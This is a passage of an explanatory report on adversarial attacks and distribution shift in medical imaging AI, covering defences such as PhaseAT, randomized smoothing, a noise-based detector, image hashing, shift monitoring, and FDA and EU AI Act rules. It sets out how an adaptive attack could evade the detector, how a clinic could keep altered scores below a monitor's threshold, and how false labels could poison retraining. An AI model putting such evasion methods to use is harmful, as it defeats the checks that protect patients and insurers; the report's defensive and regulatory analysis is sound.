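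$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(g(x)),\,f_\theta(x+\delta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where $g(x)$ is the augmented copy and $\lambda$ is a weight. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero if the model gives the same probabilities for the original, augmented and attacked images, and grows as they move apart.

RTDA defended against attacks nearly as well as adversarial training, or better. On 6,432 chest X-rays, plain adversarial training was only 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate under the stronger attacks. On ultrasound images, RTDA was more than 70% accurate under the strongest attack, compared with about 30% for an earlier combined method, but RTDA lost some accuracy on unaltered images. On mammograms, RTDA was the most accurate method up to an attack budget of 8 on the study's own scale. Every method was below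 40% at larger budgets.

The mammogram result is hard to interpret because even the ordinary network stayed above 50% until the budget reached 5. The researchers suspect that high-resolution images are harder to attack. But more pixels normally make an attack easier, as the linear example showed, so PGD may have missed the most harmful changes.

The "distribution shift" in this study was a contrast change made by software. RTDA's training images included changes of the same kind, so the test did not show how it would handle an unfamiliar scanner. Networks trained on attacked images but not on contrast changes were sensitive to the shift, and simple contrast augmentation handled it best on the mammograms. RTDA therefore seems to combine two separate benefits, one from each kind of altered image.

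Training on random changes can also help, without searching for the worst-case change. When Mai and Hall added four common kinds of image noise to the training X-rays in their COVID-19 experiment, the AUROC on images from outside hospitals rose from 0.827 to 0.879, while the AUROC on familiar sources fell from 0.886 to 0.858. When the COVID-19 and pneumonia images came from unrelated hospitals, noise still helped, but it did not remove a shortcut as obvious as the hospital's identity, and a large gap remained between familiar and outside sources.

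The best result for adversarial training on real hospital data comes from *PhaseAT* (Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues, 2026), which alters an image's Fourier transform instead of changing its pixels directly. The transform describes the image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Amplitude mostly carries appearance, such as contrast and texture, while phase carries much of the arrangement of shapes. PhaseAT searches for the most harmful small changes to the phases, keeps the amplitudes fixed, and trains the network on both the original and altered images.

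When the researchers held out each Camelyon17 hospital in turn, average accuracy at the unseen hospital rose from 77.9% to 85.7%. On retinal photographs from four sources, it rose from 51.8% to 58.1%. Gains were larger when the network was trained on data from only one hospital. In one such case, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 74.3%.

Those comparisons used networks without pre-training. Pre-training on everyday photographs raised the ordinary network's Camelyon17 average to 90.7%, a bigger improvement than PhaseAT had achieved, and adding PhaseAT raised it only to 91.7%. At one of the five hospitals, PhaseAT lowered the pre-trained network's accuracy from 92.6% to 86.9%. A developer who can use a pre-trained network therefore has much less to gain from PhaseAT.

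About half of the original improvement did not depend on an adversary either, since random phase changes of the same maximum size reached 81.9%. Sharshar and colleagues report no tests against attacks, so their results are evidence only about how the method performs at new hospitals.

Worst-case training can also be applied to hospital records, by dividing past patients into groups and minimising the loss in the group where the model does worst. This is again a minimum over a maximum, but the maximum is taken over groups of real patients instead of changes to an image. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used data from intensive care patients in Boston to test this method and several others designed for ordinary shift. They trained models on records from 2008 to 2016, grouped by year, to predict death, long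 stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator, and tested them on records from 2017 to 2019.

None of the methods reliably beat ordinary training, and the differences were small either way. Newer data made more difference. Extending the training records from 2010 to 2016 raised AUROC by up to 0.049, and training on data from 2017 to 2019 raised it by up to another 0.071. The earlier groups may have contained too little information about what would change later.

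### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack would fail. Randomized smoothing does, for small enough changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and return the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that answer on a noisy copy and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change with a total (Euclidean) size below

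$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the two probabilities are 99% and 1%, the certified radius $R$ is 0.58. The formula resembles the one by Ford and colleagues for the distance to the nearest error, which assumed a flat decision boundary. In smoothing, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

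On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of photographs against any change with a total size below 0.5. That limit is small for an image of 150,528 numbers. Changing every number by 1/255, as in the attacks by Ma and colleagues, gives a total size of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 1.5. Changing every number by 1% of the range from black to white, as in the attacks by Bortsova and colleagues, gives about 3.9.

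A radius of 0.5 would cover changing about 16,000 of the numbers, or 11% of them, by one brightness level each. It would not cover changing a single number from black to white, which has a size of 1, so it offers no protection against a typical adversarial patch. Of the attacks described earlier, it would cover only the weakest ones on pathology slides, if those images had the same number of pixels.

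More noise would enlarge the radius if the classifier's confidence stayed the same. But strong noise makes the image hard to see, as Goli and Farnia (2024) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*. Their method groups pixels to keep more of the picture visible, and it improved the guarantees on standard photograph collections. Smoothing is also slow, because the classifier must process many noisy copies of each image. Alhamoud and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image to estimate the probabilities.

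A guarantee of this kind means that the answer will not change, which does not help if the answer was already wrong. If a smoothed classifier misclassifies slides from a new hospital, smoothing may just make its mistakes more stable. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the average certified radius on everyday pictures fell by about 6% when the style was unfamiliar. On Camelyon17, certified accuracy fell about four times as much at the new hospital as it did on those pictures.

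Smoothing can help with both attacks and ordinary shift when an attacker and an ordinary user might make the same change. In one version, the model classifies randomly rotated copies of an image instead of noisy ones. If the rotations are spread evenly up to 10 degrees in either direction, and 95% of the copies get one answer and 5% get another, the answer is certain to stay the same for any rotation of less than 9 degrees. That would protect against a small tilt whether a doctor had chosen it to get an operation approved or had held the camera crookedly.

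### Detecting an attacked image

A hospital could also leave its model unchanged and add a program that looks for altered images. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska proposed a test that adds faint random noise to an image eight times and takes the median change in the model's answer. The noise hardly affects the answer for a clean image, but it can disrupt the precise pattern of an attack, so the answer moves back toward the original diagnosis. The program raises an alarm if the median change is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes seen in clean images.

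The researchers tested the detector on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, with three networks and four kinds of attack. On average, it caught 94.8% of the successful attacks (range 81.7% to 99.8%) and raised a false alarm for 3.0% of the clean images.

Even at these rates, almost all alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 images is attacked. Out of a million images, the detector would catch about 95 of the 100 attacked ones and falsely flag about 30,000 clean ones, so only about 0.3% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.01% without any loss of detection. A hospital could investigate alarms only for images that lead to an expensive or dangerous decision, but most of those alarms would probably be false too.

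Ordinary shift could cause the detector to raise more false alarms. Its threshold depends on how much added noise changes the model's answers for clean images at one hospital. If a new scanner produces images closer to the decision boundary, noise will change more of the answers, and more clean images will cross the threshold. The extra alarms might be a useful warning about the scanner, but staff could mistake them for a series of attacks.

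### Attackers who know about the defence

The attackers in the detector's test did not know about the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines the harder case, an adaptive attack, as one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. The paper says that any proposal for a defence must include an attempt at such an attack.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner showed early on that adaptive attackers could evade all ten detection methods they examined. Later, seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 turned out to rely on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks defeated all seven. Such a defence makes the gradient useless to PGD, for example by adding a step that PGD cannot follow, but the harmful changes still exist and an attacker can find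 them by searching another way.

A defence may be unsafe even if its designers have tested it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had done so. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so the researchers concluded that each defence must be tested with an attack designed for it.

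Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska do not justify their strongest claim for the noise-based detector. They first write that an attack resistant to noise would be difficult to create, which may be true. In their conclusion, they go further and claim "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", although they report no attempt to craft one. They acknowledge that the detector would be weaker against patches, but argue that a person could easily see a patch on a medical scan.

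Their attacks were also unusually easy to undo. PGD and the other step-by-step attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, which left many images barely across the decision boundary, where a little noise could push them back. An attacker could keep going after that point. When Finlayson and colleagues ran PGD for a full 20 rounds, their classifiers gave wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%.

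A more careful attacker could build the detector's noise $\eta$ into the search:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[L\big(f(x+\delta+\eta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In each round, the attacker would average the gradient over several noisy copies and keep the changes that raise the loss on most of them. Designers of adversarial patches use the same idea to make a patch work at many positions and angles. This attack might need a larger budget, and if that made the changes visible, the detector would still be useful. The certified radii suggest no such protection at the budgets used here, up to 0.01 per pixel. Running this attack would be a straightforward test, and the result would be a better guide than the 94.8% to how the detector would fare against an attacker who had read the paper.

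## Checks outside the model: data integrity, monitoring and regulation

The noise-based detector uses a single image to determine whether somebody has altered it. A hospital that kept a record of the original could instead compare the image with that record. This check works the same way for any kind of attack, so studying the model doesn't help an attacker evade it. However, it requires a reliable record made before the image was altered.

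### A fingerprint for each image

In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues proposed that imaging devices immediately store a hash of every image they produce. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one pixel by one brightness level gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it impractical to create a second file with the same hash.

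The check would go roughly like this:

1. The camera or scanner takes an image and calculates its hash.
2. The device sends the hash to a store that the people who handle the images cannot edit.
3. The image travels over the hospital's network to the archive, and later to the model.
4. Just before the model reads the image, or during an investigation, a program calculates the hash again.
5. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed since capture.

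The protection a hash gives depends on where step 1 happens and how securely the hash is stored. Mirsky and colleagues put their small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the network, so a hash calculated when the scan reached the archive would have matched the forged version. An intruder who can edit both the image and its hash can also replace the two together. In their 2019 *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues say the scheme needs hospital systems that can store hashes securely.

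Unlike a detector, a hash comparison never flags an unchanged file. But it does flag legitimate changes, such as when a hospital compresses a file or corrects a patient's name. If an archive recompresses 1% of a million images, the comparison will flag all 10,000 without showing whether the changes matter. A hospital could flag fewer legitimate changes by hashing only the pixels and storing a new hash after each authorised change.

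| Event | Do the hashes match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds faint noise to an archived image | No | The file changed after capture |
| Someone forges a tumour in an archived scan | No | The file changed after capture |
| A software update compresses the archive | No | The file changed, though nobody meant harm |
| An ophthalmologist sticks a patch on the lens | Yes | The camera recorded the patch |
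| A dermatologist chooses a convenient angle | Yes | The photograph is genuine |
| A doctor enters a false diagnosis | Yes | The entry was false from the start |
| The hospital buys a new scanner | Yes | Each file is as the scanner made it |

The 2018 preprint points out that a patch defeats hashing images at capture. A person who looked at the image would probably see the patch, but in the preprint's example, a company processes the images automatically.

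Hashes could provide some indirect evidence that a clinic selected which photographs to submit. If the camera stores a hash every time it takes a picture, an insurer can see that a clinic took twenty photographs of a mole and submitted one. That would not establish a motive, since a nurse who retakes blurred photographs would leave the same record.

Hashing is least useful for written records. A hospital can hash each entry to reveal later edits, but an entry that was false when it was entered also gets a valid hash, so hashing would do little about false billing codes.

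### Independent processing and the laboratory comparison

The preprint also suggests having a third party process the raw images, so that neither the doctor nor the insurer can manipulate them before they reach the model. A clinic's camera might send each photograph straight to an independent company, which would run the model and report the result to both sides.

Having a third party run the model would stop an insurer from adding noise to mildly positive retinal photographs, but the doctor would still control the camera. The third party would also have to be independent in practice. The companies in Medicare's WISeR trial, for example, are separate from the doctors but have a financial motive to refuse requests. Anyone who corrupted the third party's model could affect every clinic that used it.

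Finlayson and colleagues compared these measures to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal rules on how American laboratories handle and analyse patients' samples. Laboratories rely on procedures for labelling, handling and checking samples to catch a swapped tube, rather than expecting the blood test to detect it. An image model could have similar procedures around it.

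CLIA also requires laboratories that do more complicated tests to analyse samples from an outside programme, which checks their results against the correct ones. A hospital could similarly send a fixed set of images through its whole system every month. If an update had started to compress images too heavily, the model's outputs for the set would change. Because the images in the set never change, it would not reveal a new kind of patient. It also would not reveal an attacker who altered only certain patients' files.

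The comparison with a laboratory is weaker for the doctor's role, because a laboratory usually gains little from a particular result, while a dermatologist who photographs a mole may earn money if the model calls it malignant.

The *Science* article says lawmakers could "easily" amend or extend CLIA, while the preprint calls standardisation across the healthcare system an immense challenge. Both may be right, since rules are easier to change than equipment. In 2018, five companies supplied about half of the electronic records market and hundreds supplied the rest, and they had no shared method for verifying that a message had arrived unaltered.

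### Watching for ordinary shift

None of these checks would have helped with the Epic sepsis model in 2020, because the files were genuine but the patients had changed. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends handling that problem through a governance committee whose members understand both the model and how staff use it. The University of Michigan already had such a committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, and it decided to switch the sepsis model off.

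The letter divides the work between the committee and clinicians. Clinicians report predictions that conflict with their judgement and changes in practice that the IT department might not know about, such as a new template for notes. The committee must make reporting easy and tell people what happened after they reported a problem. It also arranges for the IT department to announce any change that affects a model's inputs. In Boston, such an announcement would have given warning of the new heart-rate codes before they were used for any patient.

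When a hospital adopts a model for a new setting, the letter suggests running it silently first, with its predictions hidden from clinicians. The hospital can then compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. Hiding the predictions also makes the comparison fairer, because if doctors see an alert and treat the patient in time, the predicted illness may never develop, and a correct alert will look like a false one.

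A silent trial can take a long time when the disease is rare. To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.90 to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 patients with the disease. If 2% of patients have it, the trial must include about 7,000 patients. The trial is also a poor test for attacks, because nobody has a reason to manipulate a model whose output doesn't affect care, and a backdoor stays inactive unless somebody supplies its trigger.

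After the model goes into use, the committee can track three things:

- **Inputs.** The hospital can count missing values or compare patients' ages and test results with those in the training data. It can do this the same day, but some changes are harmless, like the troponin upgrade in Toronto.
- **Outputs.** A jump in the share of patients flagged, like the one in spring 2020, is also visible at once. It could mean that the model has become less accurate or that patients are sicker.
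- **Calibration and accuracy.** These show directly whether the predictions are still right, but only once the outcomes are known. For a model of ten-year risk, that is far too late to be the only check.

The letter recommends looking at patient groups separately as well. Overall figures can hide large losses in some groups, as the Toronto records showed.

### Recalibration and retraining

If a model still ranks patients well but its risks have become too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate it. A common method adjusts the log-odds of each prediction $p$:

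$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The hospital chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the new probabilities match recent outcomes. Suppose the right correction is to halve everyone's odds, so that $b = 1$ and $a = \ln 0.5$. A prediction of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.125, or a risk of about 11%. As long as $b$ is positive, the ranking of patients by risk stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Recalibration can therefore correct for a disease that has become rarer, but it cannot repair a ranking made worse by an empty heart-rate column.

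That model needs repaired inputs or retraining. The letter suggests retraining when the hospital cannot translate the new data directly into the old format. The Boston records support trying translation first, since grouping equivalent codes worked much better than yearly retraining alone.

Subasri and colleagues tested monitoring and updating together on their Toronto records. Their monitor compared data from new patients with data from earlier ones, without requiring data on who had died. When it detected a shift, the researchers updated the mortality model on recent patients, which improved the model's overall performance early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the researchers replayed old records, the result does not show how quickly hospital staff would respond to an alarm or whether patients would benefit.

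A single updated model may not be enough for seasonal illnesses. The letter mentions using different models at different times of year, since a model retrained on winter data may do badly in summer.

### Why a small attack escapes the monitor

Suppose a hospital's model gives 10,000 patients a month a score between 0 and 1, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker changes ten of the scores from 0.1 to 0.9. The mean score rises by

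$$\frac{10 \times (0.9 - 0.1)}{10{,}000} = 0.0008$$

Chance alone makes the monthly mean vary with a standard error of

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.002$$

The attack moves the mean by less than half a standard error. If the hospital investigates only when the mean rises by three standard errors, the attacker could alter up to about 75 scores a month without those changes alone triggering an investigation.

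Monitoring for longer does not help much. If the attacker keeps altering ten scores a month, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of months and takes nearly five years to reach three standard errors. Over that time, ordinary changes in patients and equipment would almost certainly move the mean score by more than 0.0008.

Checking each clinic separately works better. If all ten altered images come from one clinic that sends 100 a month, that clinic's mean rises by 0.08, which stands out because it is four times the standard error of 0.02. A new camera could cause the same rise, though. An attacker could avoid detection by spreading the images over many clinics, but few people with a motive control that many, and a dishonest dermatologist usually has only one.

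The monitor can also count high scores instead of tracking the mean. Ten scores of 0.9 in a month are obvious if such scores almost never occur. But if 100 patients a month normally score that high, the count already varies by about ten, so ten more would be hard to notice. The attack is therefore easiest to hide where the model already gives many high scores.

Shift monitoring is designed to find changes that affect many patients. Missing a change in only ten patients is an advantage here, because a monitor that reacted to every group of ten unusual scores would produce constant false alarms.

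### When retraining learns from an attacker

Regular retraining is based on the assumption that recent data describe patients more accurately than old data, and an attacker can exploit this assumption. No published case shows this happening to a clinical model in use, but it requires only that someone who benefits from the labels also supplies them.

The clinic in the example alters ten of its 100 photographs each month. If 2% of its patients really have melanoma, two of the photographs show the disease. The clinic records a melanoma diagnosis for those two and for the ten it altered, so 12% of its patients seem to have the disease. A calibration check would find nothing wrong, because the recorded diagnoses match the high scores the model gave the altered images.

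After a year, the hospital retrains the model on 120,000 photographs, of which 120 have the clinic's false labels. Those 120 are 0.1% of the data but 10% of the clinic's own photographs. The networks that Zech and colleagues tested could recognise a hospital from its images almost perfectly, and the new model could lower its loss by giving higher scores to all photographs from that clinic's camera. The clinic would then get more positive results without altering any images.

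The same thing can happen by accident if a clinic routinely records suspected melanomas as confirmed. In either case, labels from an outside laboratory that had examined the tissue would break the cycle.

Before using a retrained model, the hospital can also test it on a fixed set of cases with independently confirmed diagnoses, and keep the previous version in case it needs to revert. But a fixed set can become outdated when the data shift. In Boston, a model that relied on the old heart-rate code would have scored better on cases from before the software change than a model that had learned the new code. The hospital therefore has to add new cases to the set and check where each one came from.

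### What American rules require

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. An insurer's claims model ordinarily does not count as one, so the FDA's rules do not cover the models that people have the clearest financial motive to manipulate.

For devices, the main binding rule on attacks is Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 (Morgan Lewis law firm blog, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025). It covers "cyber devices", which broadly means devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since March 2023, a company that applies to sell one has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, provide updates and list the software components. The section does not mention machine learning, so a company could secure the device's network connection without checking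 whether a faint pattern in an image could fool the model.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final guidance from February, makes recommendations on device design, labelling and the documents companies should submit. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are not binding but advises companies to check their practices against them.

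The FDA's more specific advice on AI is still a proposal. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance covering AI-enabled devices from development to use. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025), the draft covers data quality, bias, change management and cybersecurity. In an explainer reviewed on 22 October 2026, Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, lists data poisoning and evasion among the threats that a submission should address under the draft. The company also stresses that the draft's proposals are not current requirements.

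For ordinary shift, the draft includes monitoring after a device goes into use. MedTech Dive reports that Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, plans to issue a final version. Tarver also said that AI algorithms must be trained on data that reflect the patients they are intended for. This reduces the risk of shift at the start but doesn't address later changes in the patient population. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

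Retraining raises a separate legal problem, because a company may need a new FDA application when it changes a device significantly. To avoid this, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains. The latest final guidance on these plans is dated 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

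The plans are optional and should help companies respond faster when a hospital's patients or equipment change. They also shorten the time between collecting new data and using a model trained on it in patient care. A plan that tests only average accuracy could let a poisoned update through, since a backdoored model can pass that test.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both distribution shift and attacks in one binding article, Article 15, but the article does not yet apply to medical devices. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

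Paragraph 4 of *Article 15*, published in full on the European Commission's website, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err.

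*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) links paragraph 4 to machine-learning research on distribution shift and noise, and paragraph 5 to research on adversarial attacks. The Act therefore separates the two kinds of problem by intent, much as Gilmer and colleagues do.

Nolte and colleagues also read the standard for ordinary failures as slightly stricter than the one for attacks, because a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because developers have more control over accidental causes than over attackers. That explanation fits programming errors better than most clinical shift, because a developer has no more control over a hospital's choice of scanner or the arrival of a new disease than over a fraudulent clinic.

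The article does not define "consistent" performance, its central measure. Nolte and colleagues propose that it could mean that a score such as accuracy varies little over time, but a model that is always poor would meet that test. They also describe the usual measure of robustness, the difference in accuracy between original and changed data. This has a similar flaw, because a model can lose less accuracy than other models and still be the least accurate, as the TRADES network was on lymph-node slides from a new hospital.

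The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also a problem, because a dermatologist who adds noise to a photograph may be an authorised user of the system. The list of measures in the same paragraph refers to inputs designed to cause a mistake without specifying who designs them, so the article arguably covers this case too, but the wording is ambiguous.

Paragraph 5 also requires only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 requires technical and organisational ones. Many of the most useful protections against tampering, such as deciding who may edit an archive, are organisational. Nolte and colleagues note that a separate article partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to take both kinds of measure to ensure they follow the system's instructions.

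*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of Article 15. The rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned, and from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, in areas such as education and employment.

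Until then, makers of medical AI must follow the EU's 2017 medical-device law, which requires them to monitor their products after sale but does not list attacks on AI models.

The 2028 requirements are not final. The new regulation lets the Commission limit parts of the Act, including Article 15, for products already covered by laws that give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. Developers are also waiting for technical standards that would turn phrases like "as resilient as possible" into tests. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

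The regulation also exempts some older models. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. If retraining counts as a significant change, this could discourage a company from updating a model that has begun to fail at new hospitals.

### Acting early or waiting

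In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues asked whether healthcare should deal with adversarial attacks immediately or wait until medical AI had settled down. They drew the case for waiting from the history of the internet, whose designers kept the network simple and left many problems for users to solve at the end points when they arose. They call this the "procrastination principle", a term from a 2008 book by co-author Jonathan Zittrain.

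The argument for acting early is that hospital software is slow to change, so it would be better to build resistant systems and procedures before anyone attacks them than to repair the software afterward.

The argument for waiting was that nobody knew what the attacks would look like, so early rules might assume the wrong threat, slow useful development and leave systems too rigid to cope with the real one. The article expressed particular doubt about keeping vulnerable models out of use until they could resist attack, because such resistance was not close and the delay could harm more patients than it protected. It favored small steps, such as hashing, and did not settle the larger question of whether to wait.

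Events since then support some of the case for waiting. The best-known experiments of 2018 added faint noise to images, and there is still no well-known case of anyone doing this to a model in medical use. Meanwhile, hospitals have begun to use language models, which an attacker can mislead with a few sentences. If regulators had written a detailed rule on image noise in 2019, it would have addressed a threat that has yet to appear and missed one that needs much less skill. Several technical defences it might have required have since failed against better attacks.

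The EU's experience only partly fits the 2019 warning about unwieldy regulation. The EU passed its law in 2024, before the standards existed, and then had to postpone it. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the 2026 changes are more cosmetic than real and only bought time. But the delay came from the missing standards and authorities, and Article 15 has not become outdated as the threat has changed. Its broad phrase about inputs designed to make a model err covers a hidden instruction in a referral letter as well as noise in an X-ray.

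The FDA has waited longer, at least on AI-specific attacks. It published its draft almost six years after the *Science* article, and in August 2026 it was still asking for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). No known disaster has resulted from the delay, but this is weak evidence that waiting was safe, because so few AI errors are reported.

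Under the EU's exemption, every model on the market before August 2028 can stay there unchanged, so the delay increases the number of systems that Article 15 will not cover.

The procrastination principle is a much stronger argument for delaying rules that name a particular attack or require a particular defence than for delaying record-keeping. A hospital can hash its images, note where its training data came from and count its models' errors without predicting the next attack, and the same records help staff trace an ordinary failure after a software update. Replacing a weak model can wait until next year, but if the hospital doesn't hash this year's scans when they are made, it will have no way to check later whether they have been altered since they left the scanner.
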